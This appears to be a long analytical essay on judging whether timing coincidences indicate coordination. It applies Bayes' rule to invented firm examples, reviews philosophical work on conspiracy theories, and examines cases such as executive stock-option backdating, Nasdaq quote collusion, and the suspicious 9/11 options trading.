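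There is much less measured evidence about people missing real coordination. The studies of visual patterns give little sign that people who see too many patterns are better at catching the real ones. In the painting study, people with stronger supernatural beliefs saw less of a pattern in the Vasarely paintings, with a correlation of −0.31, and conspiracy believers did neither better nor worse than others. Müller and Hartmann likewise found that paranormal believers were worse at telling patterns from noise. But these tasks involved paintings and noisy images, so nobody can use them to estimate how often people dismiss a real agreement between firms.

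People who are equally good at detecting patterns can still differ in how much evidence they want before they call something a pattern. Suppose two analysts each examine 100 pairs of announcements, of which 50 were coordinated. The suspicious analyst identifies 45 of the 50 but wrongly flags 20 of the uncoordinated pairs. The cautious analyst identifies 30 and wrongly flags 5. Each makes 25 mistakes, and by the standard measure they are equally good at telling coordinated pairs from uncoordinated ones.

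If only 10 of the 100 pairs were coordinated and the analysts kept the same habits, the suspicious analyst would miss 1 and wrongly accuse 36, while the cautious one would miss 4 and wrongly accuse 9. The cautious analyst would now make 13 mistakes and the suspicious one 37. Caution would still be the worse policy if missing a real case did more than nine times as much harm as a false accusation. Jervis made a similar point about governments. He thought they overestimate hostility more often than they overlook it, but that correcting the habit might not help them, because trusting an aggressor can do far more harm than a needless quarrel.

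## How far a coincidence should change a belief

An analyst who wants to be neither too suspicious nor too cautious has to decide how much one coincidence should count. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, reduces this to one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98.

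Suppose an analyst starts with a 2 percent probability that the rival firms Alder and Birch have coordinated their launches. If they have, the chance that they announce on the same day is 0.8 rather than 1, because plans sometimes slip. If they haven't, the chance under the null model is 0.02. All three figures are invented to show the method. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.02, or 40, so a same-day announcement raises the odds of coordination from 2/98 to 80/98, a probability of about 45 percent.

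Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 such pairs of firms, 200 have coordinated, and 160 of those share a day. Of the 9,800 that have not coordinated, 196 share a day by coincidence. Only 160 of the 356 pairs that share a day have therefore coordinated, so innocence is still slightly more likely than not. It would be a mistake to read the 2 percent chance of a coincidence as a 2 percent chance of innocence.

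If both firms instead follow the industry's calendar, so that they would share a day with probability 0.2 even without coordination, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability of coordination rises only to about 7.5 percent. The difference comes entirely from the null model, since Alder and Birch did the same thing in both versions.

Suppose an investigator then finds an email in which a manager at Birch seems to mention a deal with Alder. Suppose also that such an email is 50 times as likely with a deal as without one. The odds of a deal rise from 8/98 to 400/98, a probability of about 80 percent. Multiplying by 50 is correct only if, under either explanation, the shared date doesn't change how likely the email is. A consultant's memo that inferred a deal from the date wouldn't raise the odds further, because the date has already been counted.

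### Several explanations at once

"Not coordinated" covers several explanations, and a coincidence changes their probabilities by different amounts. With stipulated figures again:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a shared day | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 60% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Common cause, no agreement | 20% | 0.3 | 48% |
| Imitation or one-sided timing | 18% | 0.2 | 29% |
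| Coordination | 2% | 0.8 | 13% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of all four products. Chance lost 50 points, which was most of its probability. Coordination gained only 11 of those points, while a common cause gained 28 because it was much more probable than coordination to begin with.

Further evidence against chance may not make coordination more likely. Suppose six other software firms also made announcements that morning, and that the probability of this is 0.5 if there was a common cause and 0.01 under each of the other explanations. Chance then falls to 0.4 percent, coordination falls to 0.5 percent, and a common cause rises to 98 percent. This assumes that conspirators would pick an ordinary day. If they would pick the industry's busy morning half the time, coordination stays at about 12 percent, while chance still becomes much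 less likely.

### Multiplying events that depend on each other

People who calculate the odds against a coincidence often multiply the probabilities of the separate events, which is correct only if the events are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hans Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant, where the food is tainted one night in ten. Each has an 80 percent chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10 percent chance on the others, or 17 percent overall. Multiplying 17 percent by itself gives a 2.9 percent chance that both will be ill on a given night, but the true figure is 7.3 percent.

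The error grows quickly with the number of events. If five actors ate together and had the same chances of illness, multiplying their individual chances would give a rate of about one night in 7,000 for all five being ill, when the actual rate would be about one night in 30.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence when the coincidences are not independent. Suppose a blogger finds that Alder and Birch announced on the same day, in the same city, at the same hour, with similar slogans, prices and guests. If each match had a likelihood ratio of 4 and all six were independent, the combined ratio would be 4,096, which would raise a 2 percent suspicion of coordination to 99 percent. But if both firms were at the same trade fair, the other five matches may follow from the first. In that case, the six together are only slightly stronger evidence than one match, and the probability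 of coordination should be close to 7.5 percent.

### Reichenbach's principle and two rising series

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have an earlier common cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is taken into account.

Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes a looser version of the idea from Reichenbach: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." If both lamps in a room go out together, for example, we look for a blown fuse. This version is too strong for a single event. When both of the troupe's leads are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88 percent, and on the other 12 percent of such nights they fell ill separately. A long record of shared mornings may show that Alder and Birch have some common cause, but not that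 it produced the coincidence on a particular Tuesday.

In *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that even the careful version is false. His counterexample is that British bread prices and Venetian sea levels rise together without a common cause.

Defenders of the principle reply that the sea level in one year is a good guide to the level in the next, so the yearly figures aren't independent samples. They argue that a correlation in such a record therefore doesn't show that the underlying probabilities are correlated, which is what the principle requires. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an actor who is ill today is also more likely to be ill tomorrow, so excluding every case of this kind would exclude many of the standard examples in the principle's favour. Sober thought that the attempts to save the principle had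 failed.

If Alder and Birch both make more announcements each month than the month before, their records will rank the months in the same order, whatever the reasons. Twelve such months are therefore not twelve separate pieces of evidence for a connection. It is better to check whether Birch's count rose more than usual in the months when Alder's did. If it did, something probably connects the two from month to month, though that could still be a shared seasonal pattern.

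When two firms both make announcements more often over time, they will also share more dates by chance than their average rates suggest. For example, each firm might make announcements on 2 percent of working days in the first half of the year and 10 percent in the second. An analyst who used the average of 6 percent would expect 0.9 shared days a year, but the correct figure is 1.3.

### Where the starting probability comes from

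The probability before the evidence, or prior, matters as much as the ratio:

| Probability before | After a ratio of 4 | After a ratio of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 31% | 82% |

Ideally, the prior would be the share of similar firms that coordinated, but nobody has a complete count because some agreements stay secret. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, argues that people's priors depend on how common they think deception is in their society. A lucky find by the police, for instance, looks more suspicious in a period when officers often planted evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Dentith also thinks that people set these priors too low because they underestimate how often conspiracies have occurred. That may be so, but estimating a prior from a list of real conspiracies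 also requires some idea of how many similar occasions involved none.

An analyst can easily count the timing of an event twice, first by raising the prior probability of a plot because the timing was convenient, and then by treating the same timing as evidence. Dentith's example is the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, which became public in June 2016, at a convenient time for Donald Trump. Whether such timing looks suspicious depends on how likely a plot already seemed.

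#### Details that the accepted account leaves out

Many people raise their estimate of a conspiracy because the accepted account leaves some details unexplained. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, called such details errant data. His main case was the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995, which killed 168 people. The accepted account didn't explain early news reports suggesting that a federal agency had received a warning. Other details seemed to contradict the account. For example, Timothy McVeigh, the supposed ringleader of a careful plot, drove away in a car without licence plates.

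Keeley answered that even the best theory should not fit all the data, because some of the data are false. If investigators collect 1,000 details and 2 percent are wrong, a true account will conflict with about 20 of them. A few loose ends are therefore nearly as likely under a true account as under a false one, which puts their likelihood ratio close to 1. Dentith adds that conspiracy theories have loose ends too. Some theories that blame the US government for the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, can't explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claimed responsibility.

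The Oklahoma City case also involved two coincidences of dates. The bombing came exactly two years after the fire that ended a federal siege at Waco, Texas, and prosecutors contended that McVeigh wanted revenge for the deaths there. Supporters of a rival theory noted that the day after the bombing was one month after the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and concluded that Japan had bombed Oklahoma City in revenge for a CIA attack. But if monthly anniversaries count, and the match can be a day out, any date has about a 1 in 10 chance of matching a given event. The chance of matching an exact yearly anniversary is 1 in 365, and McVeigh's anger about Waco gave him a reason to choose that date.

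Keeley objected that when inquiries keep finding nothing, believers in a conspiracy theory must suppose that the investigators joined the plot, and later that the press did. Each addition makes the theory less probable, because more things have to be true at once. He did not reject conspiracy theories for being hard to disprove, since real conspirators hide evidence, as Richard Nixon did. The philosopher Steve Clarke replied that believers can usually limit their distrust to particular people. This is a fair reply for a small plot, but not for one that several independent inquiries failed to find.

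A failed search should lower the probability of an agreement. Suppose a search of both firms' files would uncover a real agreement 70 percent of the time, and investigators find nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.3, and the 45 percent probability from the first example falls to about 20 percent.

#### Judging the class or the case

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory deserves a low prior simply for being a conspiracy theory. Particularists, including Dentith, say people should judge each theory on its own evidence. Generalists think the whole class deserves suspicion. Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, defends a mild generalism, arguing that the poor record of past conspiracy theories justifies scepticism, which good evidence can overcome.

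Whether generalism is right, meaning that conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, depends largely on how "conspiracy theory" is defined. If any theory about a conspiracy counts, the accepted account of the September 11 attacks is one, because al-Qaeda planned them in secret. Harris counts only theories that also conflict with what the relevant experts say. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) goes further and counts only theories that the testimony of better-placed people undermines. Generalism is then true by definition, which makes it less informative.

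The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a record of similar theories is a reasonable source for a prior, and the evidence in the particular case supplies the likelihood ratios. The hard part is deciding which theories count as similar. The claim that Alder and Birch fixed a launch date contradicts no expert, so Harris's argument doesn't apply to it. A better comparison would be other pairs of rivals in similar markets.

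### How long a secret lasts

The number of people who would have to keep quiet also affects how plausible a plot is. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate by how much. If N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of revealing it in a given year, his formula for the probability of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one person reveals the secret in a year.

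Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. They were the National Security Agency's internet surveillance (up to 30,000 people over six years), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis (6,700 people over 25 years), and unsound forensic work at the FBI (500 people over six years). The first two each gave a p of about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gave about 1 in 4,000. He used the lowest value so that his estimate would favor the conspirators.

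At that rate, if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known that the Moon landings were fake, the secret would have had a 95 percent chance of coming out within 3.7 years. A group of about 2,500 could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure, and a group of 125 could keep one for a century.

Most claims about timing involve far fewer people. If ten people at Alder and Birch knew of an agreement, the formula gives a 0.02 percent chance of exposure in five years, or about 1 percent with the FBI figure. The model is therefore hardly any reason to doubt a small plot, although it is a reason to doubt an enormous one. Besides, an agreement to launch on the same morning needs to stay secret only until then.

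Readers soon found that Grimes had wrongly applied a constant-risk formula to groups that shrink as members die. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes's curves rose and then fell, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the fixed risk with one added up over time. His conclusions rested on the results for groups of constant size, which did not change.

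In the discussion under nmrqip's comment, Martin Robbins objected to the paper's handling editor that nobody can get a general value of p from three cases when one gives a value over 50 times the others. Grimes acknowledged that p might also be too high because all three cases came to light. The formula also has an odd ceiling, because the part in brackets can't exceed 1. Even a secret known to a billion people would therefore take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure.

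Dentith argued that Edward Snowden and the other whistleblowers were outsiders who discovered wrongdoing, not conspirators who let something slip. This objection matters less if N includes everyone with access to the secret, as Grimes's staff totals roughly do. Dentith's more serious objection is that Grimes counted whole organisations, although a large organisation can carry out a plot that only a few of its members understand. Overcounting in the known scandals makes p too low, and overcounting in the supposed plots makes exposure look too fast. These errors cancel only if about the same share of the staff knew in each case. Grimes had already argued that in a scientific fraud, anyone who worked with the data would have to know. That is plausible for climate research but wouldn't apply to most employees of a drug company.

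### Timing that tells the explanations apart

Some details of timing are much more probable under coordination than under other explanations. A precise match is the most obvious example, but its strength as evidence depends on when press releases usually go out. If they went out at random over an eight-hour day, two on the same day would share a minute one time in 480, and the likelihood ratio in favour of coordination could be as high as 480. If half of all press releases go out at nine o'clock sharp, two will share that minute at least a quarter of the time, and the ratio can't exceed 4. Two announcements at 9:07 are therefore better evidence than two at nine. They also leave almost no time for one to copy the other, though a shared embargo could still explain them.

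Repeated matches between two firms' launch dates quickly rule out chance, but an annual trade fair could explain them. The matches are stronger evidence of coordination if the dates vary from year to year, or if one firm postpones its launch and the other does the same before the first postponement is public.

The releases that didn't coincide are also evidence. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing agreement to release flagship models together and kept to it 80 percent of the time. The chance that exactly two of OpenAI's six releases up to 22 September 2026 would match an Anthropic release would be about 1.5 percent. Under the earlier null models, which assume no agreement, the chance of two or more matches was 2 to 9 percent, almost all of it for exactly two. The record is therefore slight evidence against a standing agreement, although it doesn't rule out a deal about one date.

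A prediction made in advance avoids the problem of multiplicity. Clarke's example of a successful conspiracy theory is Watergate, where reporters' suspicions led them to correctly predict how the people involved would behave. The prediction must differ from those of rival explanations. Anyone can predict that two firms will announce something at the next trade fair. Correctly predicting that they will do so on an ordinary Thursday in May would be much more impressive, provided the same person hadn't also named ten other days.

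A date that is inconvenient for the firm that chose it is some evidence of coordination rather than foresight or a shared calendar, because firms that act alone usually pick dates that suit them. Suppose Birch launches before it has finished testing, on a day when its main customers are on holiday. An agreement with Alder could explain that, if Birch got something in return. But Birch may also have made a mistake or rushed to spoil Alder's launch, so an investigator should look for what Birch got from the supposed agreement.

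Acting on knowledge that isn't yet public is usually the best evidence of the five. Suppose Alder chooses 14 May at a closed meeting and tells no one outside the firm for three weeks. Two days after the meeting, Birch moves its own launch from June to 14 May. Birch can't have copied an announcement, because Alder hadn't made one, and if nothing else happens on that date, a shared calendar is unlikely to explain the match. Information probably passed from Alder to Birch. But a careless printer or a disloyal employee may have leaked it, in which case Birch's choice was one-sided timing. To show coordination, an investigator would still need evidence that Alder knew what Birch was doing and had agreed to it.

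## Claims from timing that were later confirmed

In the 1990s, many American chief executives seemed to know in advance when their companies' shares would rise. Much of their pay came as stock options, and the official grant dates repeatedly fell just before the shares went up. An option gives the holder the right to buy shares in later years at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. An executive who gets 100,000 options when the shares cost $20 instead of $30 therefore stands to make an extra million dollars.

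### Stock options dated at the bottom

*Good Timing* (Yermack, 1996) examined 620 stock option awards to the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. Over the 50 trading days after an award, the company's shares beat the market by more than 2 percent on average. Yermack considered and rejected several explanations, including insider trading and companies shifting the dates of their news. He concluded that companies granted options shortly before good news, a practice later called spring-loading. This explanation was sensible because executives hear their companies' good news early.

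Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, studied 5,977 awards made between 1992 and 2002. He focused on 1,668 that did not fall near the anniversary of the previous year's award, since a company with a fixed annual date has little freedom to choose it. Adjusted for movements in the overall market, the shares lost about 3 percent in the 30 trading days before these awards, then gained 2 percent in the next ten days and almost another 2 percent in the following twenty. An executive could produce this pattern by waiting until bad news was out and getting the options before good news arrived, but picking the turning point so regularly would take remarkable judgement.

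Lie's most important test used the part of each share's price movement that came from the market as a whole. An executive may know that the company is about to win a contract, but is unlikely to know that the stock market will rise on Thursday. For each award, Lie drew five random dates for the same company, between one and six months from the award. Compared with these dates, the awards tended to come after two days of weak market-driven returns and before two days of strong ones. If there were no real link, a result as strong as either would occur about three times in 1,000.

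Lie proposed that somebody had looked back over the prices and chosen a day when the shares were cheap. This practice, called backdating, requires no foresight. He admitted that executives might be able to predict the market over a few days, though he knew of no evidence that they could. He also warned that his method might be useless for identifying which companies had backdated.

From 1996 to 2004, researchers were right that the pattern was not due to chance but probably wrong about its main cause. But Yermack may have been partly right about his own sample. Lie found only a vague pattern in the awards from 1992 to 1994 and a much stronger one later, so spring-loading could have mattered more in the early years.

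All of this could have happened without any contact between the companies, because companies that look back over the same months will sometimes pick the same dip in the market. Lie found 576 cases of a shared date among his 1,668 awards, compared with an average of 502 when he assigned the dates at random within each year. But companies grant more options in some months than in others, and allowing for that would raise the expected number to about 540. The remaining excess is small, and companies backdating independently could explain it.

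#### A change in the reporting deadline

Until August 2002, companies often reported a grant months after its official date, which left plenty of time to choose a better date. A new law then allowed a better test by requiring executives, from 29 August 2002, to report grants to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, treated this as a natural experiment, an outside change that lets researchers compare explanations almost as if they had run an experiment. The deadline would make backdating much less profitable, but an executive who knew good news was coming could still get options before it.

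The pattern shrank. At comparable large companies, the average abnormal return (the return beyond what the market would predict) fell from 1.26 percent to 0.27 percent on the day after a grant, and from 3.67 percent to 0.99 percent over the 30 trading days after a grant.

Heron and Lie then divided the later grants by how quickly the executives had reported them:

| Trading days before the report | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days before | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
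|---|---|---|---|
| One or none | 670 | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| Two | 1,857 | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| Three | 546 | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| More than three | 663 | −3.1% | +7.3% |

Neither figure in the first row differs reliably from zero. When executives had almost no time to choose an earlier date, they showed no sign of good timing.

Greater caution among executives after the scandals at Enron and other companies could explain some of the fall after 2002, but not why grants reported late were much better timed than those reported promptly. Executives also chose when to report, so late reporters may have worked at smaller companies with more volatile shares, but volatility alone would not make prices fall before the grant date and rise after it. If executives had known about news still to come, it would be hard to explain why the rise mostly stopped once the report reached the SEC.

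#### One in 300 billion

In March 2006, Charles Forelle and James Bandler of the *Wall Street Journal* published the odds that individual executives' stock option grants had been so well timed by chance. Jeffrey Rich, who had run Affiliated Computer Services, received six grants between 1995 and 2002, all dated just before the shares rose. The newspaper put the odds at about 1 in 300 billion. Rich called it "blind luck". For William McGuire of the insurer UnitedHealth, the odds were 1 in 200 million or longer. The investigation won the newspaper a Pulitzer gold medal.

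A rough calculation supports the claim about McGuire. Three of his grants, in 1997, 1999 and 2000, were dated on the day of the year's lowest closing price. A randomly chosen trading day has about a 1 in 252 chance of being the lowest of its year, so the chance of picking the lowest day in all three years is about 1 in 16 million. The reporters had picked out suspicious cases, but even if they had searched 8,000 companies with one such executive each, the chance of finding a record like this would be about 1 in 2,000.

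These odds assume that companies chose the dates at random. A spokeswoman for Affiliated Computer Services said the company granted options when there was "a natural dip" in the price. If a board that did this hit the year's low one time in ten, it would do so three times in a row once in 1,000 attempts, and a search of 8,000 such companies would find about eight such records. The newspaper's odds are strong evidence against luck but much weaker evidence against granting options on dips. The promptly reported grants in Heron and Lie's study are better evidence against that. If boards generally granted options after a fall in the price, the fall should also appear before grants that executives reported within a day, but it does not.

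Company records could show what had happened in a particular case. In June 2003, more than a year before Lie's paper, the SEC accused the software company Peregrine Systems of looking back over the period between quarterly board meetings for the day with the lowest share price. An internal inquiry at another software company, Mercury Interactive, found 49 grants whose reported dates differed from the dates when the company seemed to have made them.

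Robert Therrien, the chief executive of Brooks Automation, which made equipment for chip factories, had a stock option grant dated 31 May 2000. The shares fell more than 20 percent that day and rose more than 30 percent the next. On 7 June the company filed a report, signed by Therrien, of his options activity in May. It included other transactions from 31 May but not the grant, which the company first reported in August. The omission is much more likely if the grant did not yet exist, though a forgotten entry could also explain it.

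#### How many companies did it

In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?*, Heron and Lie (2009) estimated how common the practice was. They compared the return in the 20 trading days after each grant with the return in the 20 days before it. For an honest grant, the later return should be the worse one about half the time. Suppose that a share p of all grants are manipulated and that the later return is always better for these. The share of grants with a worse later return, q, is then 0.5 × (1 − p), which gives

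p = 1 − 2q

In the 39,888 grants studied, q was about 43 percent, so roughly 14 percent were manipulated. The estimate was 23 percent for unscheduled grants made at the market price before the deadline changed, and 0.3 percent for grants reported within a day.

Even before the change, a single well-timed grant, meaning one with a better return after it than before it, was weak evidence of manipulation. Of 100 grants in the group with the 23 percent rate, 23 would be manipulated and look well timed, and about half of the other 77 would look well timed by luck. A well-timed grant would therefore have only about a 37 percent chance of being manipulated. An observer would need a series of well-timed grants, or a document, to accuse a particular executive.

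The legal results were uneven. The SEC's *Spotlight on Stock Options Backdating* lists a $468 million settlement with McGuire and cases against Brooks and Therrien. Two former executives of the telecoms company Comverse pleaded guilty. Its chief executive, Kobi Alexander, contributed $60 million to a shareholder settlement but was still living in Namibia, out of reach of US prosecutors, when CNNMoney (2010) reported on the cases.

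Other prosecutions went badly. A jury convicted Gregory Reyes, the former head of Brocade Communications, in 2007, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because a prosecutor had made a false statement to the jury, according to JURIST's *Ninth Circuit overturns stock options backdating conviction of Brocade ex-CEO* (2009). A second jury convicted him of securities fraud in 2010 but acquitted him of conspiracy, as eWeek's *Former Brocade CEO Reyes Guilty of Backdating Options, Again* reported.

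In the options scandal at the chip company Broadcom, the judge dismissed the criminal cases and overturned two guilty pleas. He found that prosecutors had hounded one founder into admitting a crime he had not committed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Broadcom executive emerges intact from options scandal* (2012). Yet Broadcom had already corrected its accounts to include $2.2 billion in options expenses, according to the same newspaper's *Judicial system takes a hit in Broadcom case*.

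These outcomes are consistent. Ribstein (2010) notes in *An epitaph for backdating* that backdating itself was legal, but accounting for it improperly was not. Prosecutors also had to prove that particular people intended to deceive. A failed prosecution is therefore only weak evidence that the dates were genuine.

### Dealers who avoided odd eighths

The next case began with a pattern in prices, and timing mattered only when the pattern stopped. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Each dealer posted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and profited from the gap. In a 1994 paper, the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers hardly ever used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. If every dealer keeps to even eighths, the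 gap can't be narrower than a quarter of a dollar.

Chance was not a serious explanation, because if odd and even eighths were equally likely, 20 independent quotes would all be even only about once in a million times, and the dealers had posted far more than 20. Christie and Schultz also looked at similar shares on the New York and American stock exchanges, where traders used all the eighths.

Several innocent explanations remained. Nasdaq dealers might have had higher costs, or they might have found round numbers easier to trade in. Like the wood pulp producers, each dealer might also have foreseen that rivals would match a better price. Christie and Schultz could not rule out unspoken collusion, but the quotes they studied contained no record of any agreement.

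Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths, and the gap between buying and selling prices in those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers in Intel and Apple did the same on the next trading day. This is excellent evidence against the cost explanation, because the cost of dealing in Microsoft shares can't have halved overnight. It is weaker evidence of an agreement. The dealers had all read the same news and had the same reason to fear a lawsuit, so the publicity could have led each of them to change separately.

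Investigators found better evidence in recordings of the dealers' telephone calls. Some traders had complained to or pressured others who narrowed the gap, which is hard to explain if each was deciding independently. In 1996, 24 firms settled a civil case with the US Justice Department and accepted monitoring of some of their traders' calls. Dealers later paid investors about $1 billion to settle private claims. The recordings are better evidence than the settlements, because the firms did not admit wrongdoing and a firm might settle just to avoid a trial.

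### One script on many stations

In March 2018, newsreaders at dozens of local American television stations read almost identical warnings about false news. Viewers in any one city would normally see only their own station's version. The pattern became famous at the end of the month, when the website Deadspin combined many of the recordings in one video.

It was obviously implausible that so many people had independently composed the same long passage, so the main alternative to coordination was a shared supplier. Local stations often read copy from news services, and the comedian Conan O'Brien had for years shown clips of newsreaders around the country repeating identical lines. Those lines had a common source, but the stations had not necessarily coordinated with each other.

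In this case, however, Sinclair Broadcast Group owned or ran all the stations. Several weeks before the video appeared, CNN had reported on internal documents in which Sinclair told its stations to record the message and supplied the script. Sinclair confirmed that it had organised the campaign and defended it as promoting responsible journalism. The coordination came from Sinclair's instructions, and the remaining dispute was about whether a company should do this to its local news.

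Timing added almost nothing to the evidence of coordination. The voices in the video speak in unison because an editor lined up the recordings, not because the stations broadcast them at the same second. The words and the instruction would have been just as convincing if every station had shown the message at a different hour.

### What dates could and could not settle

Dates were most useful in the options case because the reporting deadline changed on a known day and each later grant had a measurable delay. Heron and Lie could therefore test backdating against foresight without seeing any company's files. But they needed thousands of grants, and they couldn't tell who had chosen a particular date. At Nasdaq, the sudden change in quotes ruled out costs as the explanation, while the telephone calls showed how dealers had treated rivals who departed from the common practice. An observer with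 only the dates could not have reached either kind of conclusion about the Sinclair stations.

All three cases also left unusually good records. American companies had to file dated reports on their executives' options, securities firms recorded their traders' calls, and Sinclair had to send its script to a large number of newsrooms. Two managers who settle something over lunch may leave nothing but the coincidence. (How courts decide whether such a coincidence amounts to an agreement is a separate matter.)

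Confirmed cases are therefore a selected sample, which leaves out both the suspicions that came to nothing and many real cases. Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2 percent of 7,774 companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant between 1996 and 2005. By March 2007, only 257 companies had announced an internal review or come under federal investigation. Even if all of them were guilty, they would make up about one in nine of the estimated total. Journalists also looked for the most improbable records, so an executive who chose a fairly good date instead of the year's lowest price was less likely to be suspected.

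## Claims from timing that failed or were never settled

Some suspicious timing turns out to have an ordinary explanation once investigators identify the people responsible. In other cases nobody can get the records, and the argument goes on for decades.

### Bets against two airlines

In the days before the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody seemed to be betting against United and American, the airlines that each lost two planes in the attacks. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. A call option gives the right to buy at a fixed price. On Thursday 6 and Friday 7 September, traders in Chicago bought 4,744 puts on United's parent company and only 396 calls. On Monday 10 September, they bought 4,516 puts on American's parent company and 748 calls. Both companies' shares fell by about 40 percent when the market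 reopened after the attacks.

The finance professor Allen Poteshman tested whether this trading was unusual. In *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001* (2006), he compared trading in the days before the attacks with how options normally traded. The ratio of puts to calls, which had alarmed many people, was at a typical level, but a measure that counted only the puts investors had bought was unusually high. He concluded that this was consistent with people trading on advance knowledge.

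The 9/11 Commission could identify the buyers, which Poteshman could not. Its 2004 report called the trading "highly suspicious" on its face, but then explained it. A single American institutional investor with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95 percent of the United puts on 6 September, as part of a strategy that also included buying 115,000 shares in American on 10 September. Someone who knew about the attacks would hardly have bought those shares, which lost more than a million dollars in value when the market reopened. Investigators traced much of the buying of American puts to an options newsletter that had recommended the trade to its subscribers by fax on Sunday 9 September.

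The newsletter was a common cause. Its subscribers all bought the same thing on the same morning without agreeing to do so, and their buying would look unusual in a statistical test. Poteshman's finding that the trading was rare is therefore compatible with the Commission's explanation of why it happened.

The Commission put its explanation in an endnote that named neither the investor nor the newsletter, so readers have to take some of it on trust. The explanation also covers only "much of" the trading in American Airlines, not all of it. Even so, knowing who bought the options is far better evidence than knowing how many they bought, and little evidence remains for the claim of foreknowledge.

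In 2026, commentators raised a similar suspicion about large oil trades that came shortly before posts by President Trump that moved the price. Testing that suspicion requires a count of equally large trades that no post followed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a trade of that size occurs in one of every 20 quarter-hours and that the president writes 100 market-moving posts a year. About five of those posts would follow such a trade within fifteen minutes by chance. If the real number were 30, chance would be a poor explanation, but the traders might still have reacted to a public rumour. As with the airline options, account records would show who placed the trades, and messages might show what those people knew.

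### Three failures in one morning

On Wednesday 8 July 2015, United Airlines grounded its flights at about 8:30 a.m. New York time. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading at 11:32 a.m. for more than three and a half hours. Soon after trading stopped, the *Wall Street Journal*'s website also failed. All three failures began within a little over three hours, on a day when China's stock market was also falling sharply.

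There was one unusually good piece of evidence for an attack. Late the night before, someone posting from a Twitter account associated with the hacker group Anonymous wondered whether the next day would be bad for Wall Street and added, "we can only hope". At a Senate hearing that happened to be that afternoon, Senator Barbara Mikulski told FBI director James Comey that she didn't believe in coincidences.

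But the failures had separate causes. United blamed a faulty router. The stock exchange had installed new software the evening before, and it was incompatible with some of the systems that connected the exchange to its customers. Comey thought the newspaper's site had failed because people rushed to it for news about the exchange. If so, only two of the failures that morning were independent. The homeland security secretary said there was no sign of malicious activity at United or the exchange.

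Two such failures in a day aren't very rare. Suppose that 100 organisations are prominent enough to make national news when their computers fail, and that each has such a failure once every two years. That makes 50 failures a year. If the failures are independent, two or more will fall on the same day about three times a year.

The tweet is harder to quantify. It named no target or method, and its author could have been thinking of the Chinese market. People hostile to banks will often post that they hope for a bad day on Wall Street, and others forget those posts when nothing happens. A forecast that the exchange would stop trading before noon would have deserved much more attention.

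The exchange's explanation was the most convincing of the three because it described a specific incompatibility. Comey's account of the newspaper's failure was an inference, and the site's traffic records would be better evidence. Still, the claim required one attacker to have caused all three events, so a bad software update at the exchange is enough to refute it.

### Terror warnings after bad news

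In October 2005, the MSNBC presenter Keith Olbermann broadcast a timeline called "The Nexus of Politics and Terror". It paired political setbacks for President George W. Bush with terrorism announcements that soon followed. Olbermann presented ten pairs on air and published three more online. He reminded viewers that one event following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second.

On Thursday 6 June 2002, the FBI agent Coleen Rowley told the Senate how the bureau had mishandled warnings before the September 11 attacks. Four days later the attorney general, John Ashcroft, interrupted a visit to Moscow to announce the arrest of José Padilla, whom he linked to a plot to explode a radioactive bomb. The government had been holding Padilla since 8 May, so it could have announced the arrest at any time in the previous month.

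On 1 August 2004, three days after John Kerry accepted the Democratic nomination for president, the government raised the alert level for financial buildings in New York, Newark and Washington. Officials soon admitted that much of the information behind the alert was three or four years old.

There is another explanation for the timing of each pair. A court was due to consider Padilla's detention on 11 June, and the government moved him to military custody two days earlier. This deadline explains the date of the announcement without reference to Rowley. The surveillance reports behind the August 2004 alert were old, but the government had only just obtained them from computers seized in Pakistan. Dhiren Barot, who had compiled them, later pleaded guilty in London to conspiracy to murder.

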